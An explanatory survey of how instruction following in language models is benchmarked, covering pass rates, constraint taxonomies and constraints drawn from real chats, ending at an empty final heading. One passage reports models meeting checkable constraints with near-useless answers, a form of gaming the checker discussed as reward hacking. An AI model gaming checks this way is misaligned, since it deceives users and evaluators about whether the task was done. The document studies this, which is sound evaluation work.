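# Fine-grained taxonomies for evaluating instruction following in large language models

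## What instruction following is and how it is scored

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer a request as the request specifies. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a method for marking the answers. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 of them. Many of these benchmarks split each request into separate requirements and mark them one by one.

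An office worker might attach a document and write: "Summarise this report on customer complaints. Keep it under 100 words, use a bulleted list, include the word 'refund', avoid the word 'failure', and keep the tone reassuring." The core task is the summary. The request also places five requirements on the answer, and each one is called a constraint.

Constraints are grouped into types, and types into categories. A limit of 100 words and a limit of 250 words belong to the same type, number of words. Number of words and number of sentences both belong to the category of length. A benchmark's taxonomy is its full set of categories and types. For example, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 types into five categories: formatting, lexical, syntactic, semantic, and business or legal. In its taxonomy, required and forbidden words are lexical constraints,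 a bulleted list is a formatting constraint, and tone is a semantic constraint.

A short program can check four of the five constraints on the summary. It counts the words, looks for a bullet mark at the start of each line and searches the text for "refund" and "failure". Constraints that a program can check this way are called verifiable, and the program is called a checker. The person who writes the checker still has to make some decisions, such as whether "refunded" counts as "refund". Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the most widely used benchmark of verifiable constraints, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable.

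The reassuring tone is a judged constraint, meaning that a person or another language model has to assess it because no program can do so reliably. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge model. In the standard prompt of *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, the judge receives the request, the answer and a list of constraints, and must label each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" independently of the others. Other benchmarks use a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the tone reassuring?". Some papers use the terms hard and soft constraints instead. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classifies length and keywords as hard, and style, structure and method of reasoning as soft.

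### Two pass rates

Benchmarks commonly turn the marks into an overall figure in one of two ways. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the answers met. The prompt-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which the answer met every constraint. If a met constraint scores 1 and an unmet one scores 0, the constraint-level rate is the average of all the scores, and the prompt-level rate is the average, across prompts, of the product of each prompt's scores.

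| Prompt | Constraints | Met | Every constraint met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of complaints | 5 | 4 | No |
| Product description | 4 | 3 | No |
| Reply to an email | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The three answers in this invented set met 10 of 12 constraints, a constraint-level pass rate of 83%. Only the email reply met all of its constraints, so the prompt-level pass rate is 33%. If both misses had been in the summary, the product description would also have met all of its constraints. The prompt-level rate would then be 67%, while the constraint-level rate would still be 83%.

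Results from real models show the same gap between the two scores. Zhou and colleagues reported that in late 2023 GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints in IFEval and met all the constraints on 76.89% of its prompts. The gap is small partly because IFEval prompts average only about one and a half constraints. AdvancedIF, a benchmark with checklists written by experts, averages six to ten items per prompt. On part of it, the small model Qwen3-4B met 70.11% of the checklist items but satisfied the whole checklist on only 30.85% of the prompts, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026). Some widening is expected as prompts include more constraints, because each one is another chance to fail.

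The names of the two rates vary across papers. Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level accuracy" to mean the share of constraints met within one answer, averaged over all answers. On the invented set, that measure is 85%, close to the constraint-level rate and far from the all-or-nothing rate.

Which rate matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to forward the summary unedited needs all five constraints met, and the prompt-level rate estimates how often that happens. The constraint-level rate is more useful to a developer looking for a weakness, because it can be split by constraint type. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) reports that four frontier models scored similarly on most types. On constraints about code snippets, however, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and the other three scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

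### The core task and its constraints

Neither pass rate necessarily reflects how well the model did the core task. In Qi and colleagues' formal description, a benchmark combines a core task *x* with a set of constraints *C*, gives both to the model, and checks the output against *C*. Many benchmarks never check whether the output still solves *x*.

A 140-word summary of the complaints can be accurate and readable but still break the 100-word limit. A single bullet point containing only the word "refund" would be useless as a summary, but it would pass all four checkers because it is under 100 words, forms a list, contains the required word and avoids the forbidden one.

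Current models do produce answers of this kind. Yoon and colleagues tested models on IFBench, a benchmark that adds verifiable constraints to ordinary requests, and had three judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request itself. One prompt required the answer to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the checker but was rated 2.00 by the judges. Without this constraint, the model wrote a proper explanation, which they rated 9.33.

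That is a single, well-chosen example, but across the frontier models in the study, those that met more constraints also tended to give worse answers to the request. All the models compared answered well without the constraints, so a general weakness at the tasks does not explain the pattern. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because certain constraints leave little room for a good answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of the models that score answers during training, removed the strictest word-level constraints for this reason, including one that required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

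An experiment by Qi and colleagues largely avoids this difficulty. They collected mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks that a model had solved without any constraints. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints that it already met, such as its length or method of solution, and gave the model the task again with those constraints attached. The model had therefore already written a correct answer that met all five. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 85.0% of the question-answering tasks and 92.6% of the programming tasks the second time. GPT-4.1 mini, which met 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval, solved only 50.8% of its programming tasks again.

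Part of that loss comes from the longer prompts. As a control, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding any constraints. Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 91.3% when the constraints were added. For this model, about half of the drop would have appeared with a longer prompt alone. The rest suggests that constraints can interfere with a task the model is able to do.

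Researchers disagree about whether instruction following includes doing the core task. Purpura and colleagues exclude it so that they can measure compliance on its own and attach the same constraints to many different tasks. Goldstein and colleagues define instruction following as meeting the constraints while still performing the task. In their benchmark, the model drafts a document, and constraints scored by a judge specify what each section has to cover, so an answer that gets only the formatting right scores close to zero. The narrow definition gives a cleaner measurement, but an answer that does the task badly, such as a one-word summary, can score high under it. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to weigh the two goals against each other. *RewardBench 2* leaves open whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good answer that misses it.

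### Ratings before constraint-based tests

Before tests of separate constraints became common, researchers relied mostly on people's overall opinion of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI presented its InstructGPT models, describes the usual arrangement. About 40 contractors ranked answers to the same prompt, four to nine at a time. The main measure was how often people preferred one model's answer to another's. The contractors also rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and filled in a short form of yes-or-no items. One item recorded whether the answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction, so a single yes or no would have had to cover all five constraints on the summary of complaints.

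An overall opinion of an answer combines many qualities, which people weigh differently. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in 73% to 77% of comparisons. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that agreement was 66% and 63% on two other preference datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They built a set of 419 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other departed from it, often in a more polished or engaging style. Experts who judged only whether the answer followed the instruction agreed 94% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had discarded or edited pairs without a clear winner. Still, it shows that people can agree closely on whether an answer follows an instruction when they don't also have to judge which answer they prefer overall.

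Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much specific errors lower an answer's overall rating. One group of annotators marked 900 answers for ten types of error, including factual mistakes and failures of formatting or length, and a different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers and found that annotators overlooked more factual errors when the text sounded confident.

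A developer can therefore learn little from a single rating about what to fix. The summary of complaints that scores 5 out of 7 may be too long, lack the word "refund", or misreport the complaints. It may also contain no errors and merely sound hesitant. The same problem remains when a judge model gives the single rating instead of a human, and *RubricRAG* (2026) still raises this objection to such judges.

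### Why an answer misses a constraint

Marking each constraint separately shows which ones an answer failed, but not why. For example, if the summary is 140 words long, the checker records a failure that could have at least six different explanations.

The model may have misread the request, for instance by applying the limit to each bullet point or losing track of it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a misreading sometimes appears in that reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, classifies a failure as an identification failure when the written reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that should have governed the answer.

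The model may also have interpreted the limit correctly but been unable to keep to it. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which do not correspond exactly to words or letters. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is why some models struggle with word counts. They offer a similar explanation for lower scores on answers that must be entirely in capitals. Six leading models averaged 79.7% on that instruction, compared with 99.1% on adding a title in a set format. The researchers did not test either explanation.

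A model may fail from overload rather than inability, following each of the five constraints alone but dropping one when given all five together. Goldstein and colleagues saw signs of overload in the small model GPT-5 nano. Its score on one section of a document fell when other sections had more constraints, even though the number in that section stayed the same.

Sometimes the constraints conflict. One IFEval prompt required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to use no commas, so no answer could pass. Instructions from different sources can also conflict, as when a customer's message contradicts a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. The model may then identify both instructions but prioritise the wrong one.

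A fifth possibility is habit. Training can make a model's default behaviour, meaning what it does without the instruction, hard to override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) gives the example of a strict instruction to avoid bullet points, which models frequently fail to follow. A model trained to favour thorough answers might write 140 words for the same reason.

Finally, a checker may fail a correct answer. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that required the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker was set to require fewer than six, so it failed every answer that obeyed the prompt. Another prompt required the "#" sign at least four times, but its checker could count only the letters from a to z. Such errors matter more as models improve. GPT-5 reached 95.9% on IFEval, which leaves about 22 failures among 541 prompts, so a handful of faulty test cases would account for a good part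 of its recorded failures.

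## How instructions are divided into categories

A model can break a word limit for many reasons, and one failure is little evidence of which one applies. If the same model also breaks limits on sentences and paragraphs but gets every required format right, a problem with counting becomes a more likely explanation. Benchmark designers group constraints into categories to reveal patterns like this. How much a developer can learn from a category score depends on which constraints are grouped together, and designers group them quite differently.

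### Bottom-up and top-down construction

Purpura and colleagues distinguish two ways of building a benchmark. In a bottom-up design, researchers start with simple constraints that they can check one at a time, then combine them into prompts. In a top-down design, they start with a whole request and break it down into its requirements.

IFEval has a bottom-up design. Zhou and colleagues listed 25 types of constraint that they considered easy to verify or common in real use, and sorted them into nine groups. To write a prompt, they attached one to three constraints to a basic request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then edited the results by hand. Every constraint has a checker from the start, but, as Purpura and colleagues object, some are requirements that few people would set, such as two answers separated by exactly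 six asterisks. Their own benchmark, MOSAIC, is also bottom-up, but its 21 constraints, such as short paragraphs or a placeholder for the customer's first name, suit business writing.

Two other bottom-up benchmarks rely entirely on checkers. For *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with real chatbot requests and had GPT-4o add one or two constraints at a time from a category that the request did not yet include. Six annotators reviewed all 9,106 resulting prompts and their checkers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) presents Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark of 36 constraint types. Each type had to have a reliable checker and combine easily with other constraints. A constraint that fixed the number of sentences, the number of words and their order all at once would have ruled out too many combinations.

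*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an example of the top-down approach. One expert broke each request into yes-or-no questions, and a second expert confirmed them. A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and a two-sentence summary became eight questions. The researchers then labelled each question with up to three of five categories. For instance, they labelled the question of whether an answer is a critique of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as content, because it specifies the painting, and as format, because a critique is a particular kind of text. The double label is reasonable, but one failure then lowers two category scores, and readers cannot tell from either score which part the model got wrong. *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, avoids this overlap by having GPT-4o assign each requirement to the single category that fits best. Two annotators checked a 10% sample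 of the instructions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined both approaches for Chinese in *CFBench*. They collected 800,000 logged queries from chatbot sites and more than 300,000 examples from language-processing tasks, and filtered them to about 30,000 requests. GPT-4 extracted about 5,000 distinct constraints from these. Three experts reduced the list to 1,000 and arranged it in 10 categories and 25 subcategories. The taxonomy has a broad empirical basis, but its categories came partly from the prompt for GPT-4, which already gave content, numerical, style and format constraints as common types. These became four of the ten categories.

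Many of the categories in two further benchmarks come from earlier research on controlled text generation, which studies how to make a program write on a given topic or in a given style. The two are *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and ComplexBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024).

| Benchmark | Source and year | Categories and types | Basis of division | Method of checking |
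|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | 9 groups, 25 types | Visible features of the answer | Program |
| FollowBench | Jiang and colleagues, 2023 | 5 categories, plus a mixed one | Aspect of the answer, or material added to the prompt | Program for closed tasks, judge for open ones |
| InFoBench | Qin and colleagues, 2024 | 5 categories | Aspect of the answer, with overlaps | Judge |
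| ComplexBench | Wen and colleagues, 2024 | 4 groups, 19 types | Aspect of the answer, plus how constraints combine | Judge, with programs for countable requirements |
| CFBench | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 10 categories, 25 types | Aspect of the answer, or form of the instruction | Judge |
| MulDimIF | Ye and colleagues, 2025 | 4 categories, 13 types | Visible features of the answer, plus presentation and difficulty | Program |
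| MOSAIC | Purpura and colleagues, 2026 | 5 groups, 21 types | Level of language, or business purpose | Program for the formatting, lexical and syntactic groups |
| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | Vasileva, 2026 | 8 dimensions, 36 types | Processing that the constraint demands | Program |

A taxonomy with more types does not necessarily cover a wider range of instructions. MulDimIF counts English, Chinese and other languages as three types, while IFEval has one type for the language of the answer. Constraint Saturation Evaluation has the most types in the table but none for tone, because a program could not check tone.

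### Principles of division

Most of these schemes sort constraints by the property of the answer that they restrict. MulDimIF does so consistently, with categories for content (keywords, punctuation and set identifiers), format (XML, tables, Markdown and JSON), language, and length (words, sentences and paragraphs). Applying such a scheme requires no theory of how models work, and a developer who sees a low score on length knows which property of the answers to inspect. However, constraints on the same property can require the model to do different things. IFEval's letter-case group includes writing the whole answer in capitals, which requires applying one rule throughout, and using a certain number of capitalised words, which requires counting.

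Constraint Saturation Evaluation instead groups constraints by what the model must do to comply. Vasileva selected them to cover a range of processing demands. The lexical dimension includes avoiding a word, the ordering dimension includes making each sentence longer than the last, and the relational dimension includes filling in a logic grid. This grouping could reflect the causes of failure more closely, but it depends on a guess about how models process each constraint, and such a guess is harder to confirm than a description of the text.

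Researchers also group constraints by how they check them. The division into hard and soft constraints depends on whether a program can reliably check them, and IFEval similarly names two of its groups "detectable format" and "detectable content". This division is useful for planning a test but has little to do with how difficult a constraint is for the model. If someone wrote a program that reliably recognised a reassuring tone, tone would move from soft to hard, but writing reassuringly would be just as difficult as before.

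Several schemes use more than one principle to divide instructions. In FollowBench, three categories describe the answer's content (films released before 1990), style (the manner of Shakespeare) and format (a table with two named columns). The situation category instead covers background information in the prompt. For example, a user who asks how to be more productive at home might mention having a small child, and the model has to work out how this affects its advice. In the example category, the prompt contains sample questions and answers, some of them in a misleading template, and the model must continue the right pattern. Jiang and colleagues made the tests harder by adding up to five constraints from the same category, one at a time. The mixed category combines constraints from different categories.

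MulDimIF instead treats examples as one of three patterns for presenting a constraint, alongside a point-by-point list and requirements worked into the running text. A constraint from any category can appear in any pattern. Examples were one of the hardest categories in FollowBench, but most models tested on MulDimIF did best when the prompt contained examples. The results probably differ because FollowBench includes misleading examples and MulDimIF uses helpful ones.

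MulDimIF's remaining axis is difficulty, which has four levels. Prompts at the lowest level have one or two constraints from a single category, while those at the highest have four to eight constraints from all four categories. Because the number of constraints and the number of categories increase together, a lower score at the highest level could be due to either.

Prohibitions are also categorized inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues gave CFBench an "inverse" category for instructions that rule something out, and a lexical type under content for instructions about the use of particular words. An instruction to avoid the word "failure" fits both. IFEval, ComplexBench and MOSAIC put required and forbidden words in the same category. If a model had trouble with prohibitions in general, its score in that category would average its failures on forbidden words with its successes on required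 ones.

Categories designed for English text do not always suit other languages or images. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 8 categories and 52 subcategories, in English and Chinese, for models that process images as well as text. Rules about capital letters apply only to the English prompts, because Chinese has no letter case, and length limits in Chinese count characters rather than words. The paper also adds a category called instruction hijacking. In these tests, an image contains a printed task, but the user asks only for a transcription of the text, and the model fails if it performs the task instead. This category is defined by a conflict between two instructions, so it does not fit a scheme based on properties of the answer.

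### Three constraints under six schemes

Three constraints from MOSAIC show how far the schemes diverge. The first requires an answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read. The second sets a target of 70 to 80 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. The third forbids superlatives such as "best" unless the answer cites a supporting source. In the table, italics mark placements inferred from a benchmark's published definitions because the benchmark does not list the constraint itself.

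| Scheme | JSON format | Reading-ease score | No unsupported superlatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | Formatting | Lexical | Business/legal |
| IFEval | Detectable format | No matching type | *Keywords (forbidden words)* |
| InFoBench | *Format* | *Number, style or both* | *Linguistic* |
| ComplexBench | Format | *Semantic (language style)* | *Lexical (keywords) or utility (factuality)* |
| CFBench | Format | *Stylistic (audience)* | *Inverse* |
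| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | Relational, as part of a scene graph | No matching type | *Lexical (forbidden word)* |

All but one of the schemes classify JSON as a format constraint. In the exception, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the JSON constraint asks for a scene graph, a structured description of objects and the relations between them. Vasileva classified it by the relations, although Markdown tables and bulleted lists count as format in the same benchmark.

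The reading-ease score is harder to place because it depends on two properties of the text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Shorter words and shorter sentences both raise the score, but only the effect of word length fits MOSAIC's lexical label. MOSAIC also has a separate syntactic constraint that no sentence may exceed 25 words. A model that writes long sentences could therefore lose marks in both categories for the same fault.

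The schemes differ most in how they classify the rule about superlatives. Purpura and colleagues classified it by the reason a company would have for imposing it, whereas CFBench classifies it as a prohibition. Under ComplexBench, it could be a list of forbidden words or a question of factual accuracy. A program can find the word "best", but someone has to judge whether the cited source supports the claim. A model might break the rule because it tends to write promotional prose or because it cannot find a suitable source, and none of these labels distinguishes between the two causes.

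Scores with the same label are not comparable across benchmarks because benchmarks group instructions differently. For example, the lexical score includes the use of positive language in MOSAIC and the ratio of vowels to consonants in Constraint Saturation Evaluation.

### How constraints combine

These categories describe constraints one at a time. Wen and colleagues added a second axis to ComplexBench for the way in which the parts of a request fit together. Its simplest value is a single constraint, and there are three ways of combining several:

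- **And:** all the constraints apply to the same answer at once, as in the summary of customer complaints with its five constraints.
- **Chain:** the model completes several tasks in order, each with its own constraints. One request asks for an introduction to the *Mona Lisa* that gives the year of its creation, then describes the background, then sums up its impact.
- **Selection:** a condition determines which constraints apply. For example, the model must describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it does not.

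A nested request places one of these structures inside another. For example, the model might have to classify a customer's comment as positive or negative and, only if it is negative, choose between two further tasks depending on whether the complaint is about the product itself.

The second axis helps diagnose errors because the same constraint can appear in any structure. Suppose a model describes the *Mona Lisa* in English when the condition requires Chinese. It may have ignored the language constraint or correctly followed the wrong branch. A score for language constraints alone would not distinguish these errors.

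Wen and colleagues checked whether the structures covered real use by sampling 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a chat service with more than a million daily users. Every request fitted the scheme. The everyday requests had fairly simple structures, while the professional ones also included selection and nesting. The sample comes from a single service, but it suggests that a benchmark limited to "and" structures would leave out some professional requests.

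When annotators wrote selection prompts with two branches, they made the first branch correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always chose the first would have scored well. The researchers rewrote the conditions until each position was correct equally often.

GPT-4, the highest-scoring model overall in their 2024 comparison, scored 0.881 on "and" prompts, 0.766 on chains and 0.765 on selections. The number of constraints cannot explain the lower score on selections, because selection prompts had fewer constraints on average than "and" prompts. Length might explain it, since selection prompts were more than twice as long on average. The scoring also contributes, because a wrong choice of branch fails every requirement in that branch.

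A stricter test gives better evidence that models have trouble with conditions. The researchers grouped prompts that differed only in the condition, so that each called for a different branch, and counted a group as passed only if the model answered every prompt in it correctly. On nested selections, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups, so some of its successes on individual prompts did not depend on handling the condition reliably.

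### Deriving the categories automatically

In all these schemes, people settled the categories in advance. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, had software derive them from the test items instead. The method has four steps:

1. A language model describes the ability that each item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers.
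3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups with similar embeddings, then divides each group again, and continues down to single items. At each step it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the division that separates the items most clearly.
4. Working upwards from the single items, a language model writes a description of each group that summarises the descriptions below it.

The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the root and one item at each leaf. To find a model's weaknesses, the program moves down from the root and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold set by the user. It reports a group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. If a model is poor at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the program does not report algebra as a whole and looks further down the tree.

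The main advantage over expert design is that nobody has to choose the level of detail beforehand. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. The tree can also contain groups that no designer would have planned. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group described as inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. The low ranking therefore reflected a weakness in the voting, which the group's description did not reveal.

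Zeng, Wang and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier automatic methods. EvalTree was generally more accurate at identifying ten weaknesses planted in simulated results. They also trained a small model on new problems aimed at weaknesses EvalTree had found. The model's accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with training on as many general mathematics problems. Listing 20 weaknesses with the other two methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much in model use. None of these comparisons included an expert-designed taxonomy, so they do not show that automatic categories are better than expert ones.

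EvalTree gives each item only one place in the tree, which is a drawback for instruction following. The summary of complaints would receive one description for all five constraints, and a broken word limit would count against the whole prompt's group. Researchers could enter each constraint as a separate item, but Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and chat requests, not on a benchmark of constraints.

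The automatic groups also have no fixed definitions. A new set of items produces a new tree, and a group about length in one tree may not appear in another. An expert scheme such as IFEval's can be reused on new prompts, which makes it easier to track a model's weakness over time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues list better human control over the tree's level of detail as future work.

### Categories and abilities

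EvalTree groups items by how a language model describes them, while experts group constraints by how people describe them. Neither method shows that a category corresponds to a separate ability in the model being tested. Good design can make definitions clear, coverage wide and labels consistent. For FollowBench, two annotators assessed whether each instruction suited its category, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement shows that people can recognise the categories, but not that models' failures fall into the same categories.

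Unequal scores are weak evidence too, since one category may simply contain harder constraints. It is more informative when two models score higher on opposite categories. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 84% on content and 49% on language, while Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode scored 88% and 92%, so language constraints were not harder for every model. But Claude's low language score could come from one specific habit, such as switching to English, rather than a general weakness with language constraints.

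Scores also vary within categories. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models did poorly on limits to the number of words and sentences but better on the number of documents, although all three are numerical constraints in CFBench.

If a category corresponds to an ability, its constraints should tend to fail in the same answers, and training on some of them should improve the others. Vasileva tested the first prediction and found that constraints from the same dimension were not significantly more likely to fail together than constraints from different dimensions. For example, acrostics (classed as lexical) and sentence counts (classed as structural) often failed together because both depend on how many sentences the model writes.

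## What users ask for, and where deployed systems fail

Most of the benchmarks described so far use constraints that researchers chose or wrote. Scores on them are a good guide to how well models follow instructions in everyday use only if users set similar constraints. Several groups have therefore collected constraints from logged chats, and others have studied the instructions that companies give to their language model applications.

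### Constraints in logged chats

In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) introduced RealInstruct, an early benchmark of real requests with several constraints. They took the first message from conversations that people had shared online and removed any that were about code or not in English. One language model picked out the requests with constraints, and GPT-4 split each into a task, its context and a list of constraints. The test set has 302 requests with 1,055 constraints, which the researchers sorted by hand into 22 groups.

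Constraints are common in such data, but how common is uncertain. The classifier found them in 44% of the English requests that did not concern code. The researchers checked a subset by hand, found constraints in 30%, and used that figure as their estimate for real requests in general. However, under their guidelines, reviewers were to check requests that the classifier had already flagged. If the 30% refers only to flagged requests, the overall share would be closer to 13%.

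*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations from 2023, mostly from the Chatbot Arena site. It also uses only first messages, and it leaves out code, toxic language and non-English messages. It keeps the 10% of the remaining messages that a classifier was most confident contained constraints. GPT-4o then split these into separate constraints. The collection has 7,523 requests with 24,731 different constraints, an average of 3.25 per request.

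Lior and colleagues drew up eight categories from earlier taxonomies and the most frequent words in the constraints, and had DeepSeek-V3 assign each constraint to one. The two content categories, "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis", were the most common, and editing was the rarest. The table gives an example of each category and compares it with the program-checkable types in IFEval, MulDimIF, MOSAIC and Constraint Saturation Evaluation. The comparison is an inference from the published definitions.

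| Category in WildIFEval | Example | Closest program-checked types |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Exact words, but not ideas |
| Focus or emphasis | Concentrate on a policy's economic effects | None |
| Style and tone | Sound professional and encouraging | Rough substitutes, such as a reading-ease score |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | None |
| Quality | Keep the information accurate | None |
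| Format and structure | List restaurants in a set layout | JSON, tables, bulleted lists |
| Length | Write a poem of 16 lines | Words, sentences, paragraphs |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words | Little beyond repeating a given text |

Some of the labels are wrong. The yoga coach had to point out three faults in a student's pose, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled this constraint as editing, although the request included no text to edit. Splitting requests automatically is also unreliable. Ferraz and colleagues had to correct GPT-4's work on 42.4% of their 302 test requests. Lior and colleagues used a newer model with a prompt from the same study and acknowledge that this step can introduce errors.

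Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, took constraints from the same million conversations, so their collection is not independent evidence of what people ask for. They used three judge models to select constraints that would apply to almost any question. A constraint stayed only if it suited at least 70% of 100 sampled tasks and models usually broke it when the prompt didn't include it. The second test removed "Answer in proper English", for example, which models do by default. The judges also had to agree on whether answers met the constraint, which ruled out "Write a creative response".

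The final pool has 1,446 constraints in four of InFoBench's five categories: linguistic guidelines, style rules, format specifications and number limits. The researchers left out the fifth, content, partly because its constraints were harder to extract and partly because few apply to more than one task. The pool is useful for building tests, but it cannot show how often people set each kind of constraint because of this choice and the filters.

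### Common requests and tested types

IFEval, the most widely used program-checked benchmark, covers few of the constraints people set in these chats. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct matched any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appeared. IFEval's largest omissions are requests to cover a particular idea, emphasise one aspect of a topic, or write in a particular role or tone.

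Content constraints are hard to include because they are specific to particular tasks. A checker for a 100-word limit works on any answer, but a checker for whether a poem mentions a puppy's black spots is useful only for that poem. Lior and colleagues saw this difference when they mapped the constraints by similarity of meaning. Length and format constraints formed compact clusters, while content constraints were scattered.

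Identifying which tested types users rarely request is harder. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which adapts IFEval to 14 Indian languages, lists original types such as a set number of placeholders, two separate responses and a set frequency of capitalised words. None of these three appears among the 50 examples that Canaverde and colleagues print from their pool. The examples include answers in JSON, bullet points, two paragraphs, a named language and a ban on the word "and", all of which resemble types in IFEval.

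Some constraints that real users set are as odd as those researchers invent. People told chatbots to replace every "c" with "b", to use no word longer than nine letters, and to avoid all pronouns. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare models, so some of these instructions were probably tests. Lior and colleagues also noticed that some requests with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying something it should refuse to say. These logs of real requests are not a representative sample of how people use chatbots at work.

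Real requests also combine constraints in ways that many benchmarks do not. *ComplexIF* (2026) makes the criticism that benchmarks usually test either format or meaning, although real requests often mix the two. Lior and colleagues measured which categories occur together with pointwise mutual information, which compares the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

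Persona and tone had a slightly positive value, meaning that they appeared in the same request slightly more often than chance would predict. Format constraints appeared with tone or persona less often than expected, so a request for both a table and a Shakespearean voice is less typical of these chats than one that combines a persona with a tone.

### Failures on real requests

GPT-4 missed at least one constraint in 21.2% of the RealInstruct requests, although it met 91.9% of the individual constraints. On WildIFEval, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of 14 models, missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the difference between their figures does not show a change over time. All these models are now old, and the differences between categories are probably more informative than the totals.

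Length was the hardest category in WildIFEval, followed by format and structure, while models usually handled emphasis well. Lior and colleagues read the requests that most models had failed and found that the majority involved length, particularly exact numbers of words or smaller units, such as a request for a 300-word script. Program-checked benchmarks concentrate on length and on format and structure, which were less common in the chats than content but harder for models. Their mix of constraints doesn't represent what users ask for, but it does cover real weaknesses.

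Models' difficulty with length constraints could come partly from the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 judged every constraint in WildIFEval, including exact word counts, and a language model can miscount where a short program would not. Lior and colleagues suggest matching the checking method to the constraint in future tests.

Ferraz and colleagues saw failures on numbers too, as well as on negations and long requests. WildIFEval cannot confirm the failures on negations because, like IFEval, it puts things to include and things to avoid in the same category.

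Lior and colleagues found that the models ranked in largely the same order across the eight categories. The main exception was persona, where the ranking differed from those in most categories but resembled the one for style and tone. This suggests that persona and tone share something the other categories lack. The general agreement is less informative about whether the categories draw on separate abilities, because the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

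Models ranked in nearly the same order on WildIFEval as on IFEval, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But the WildIFEval ranking was even closer to the ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a tau of 0.96. The agreement between WildIFEval and IFEval is therefore weak evidence that IFEval measures how well a model handles real constraints.

In Ferraz and colleagues' study, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint on 79.3% of IFEval prompts and the small model Mistral 7B on 60.1%. On RealInstruct the gap was much smaller, with GPT-4 at 78.8% and Mistral at 75.2%. IFEval's constraints may be harder than typical ones, as Ferraz and colleagues argue. The judge for RealInstruct, GPT-4 Turbo, may also have missed some of Mistral's failures.

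### Instructions in working applications

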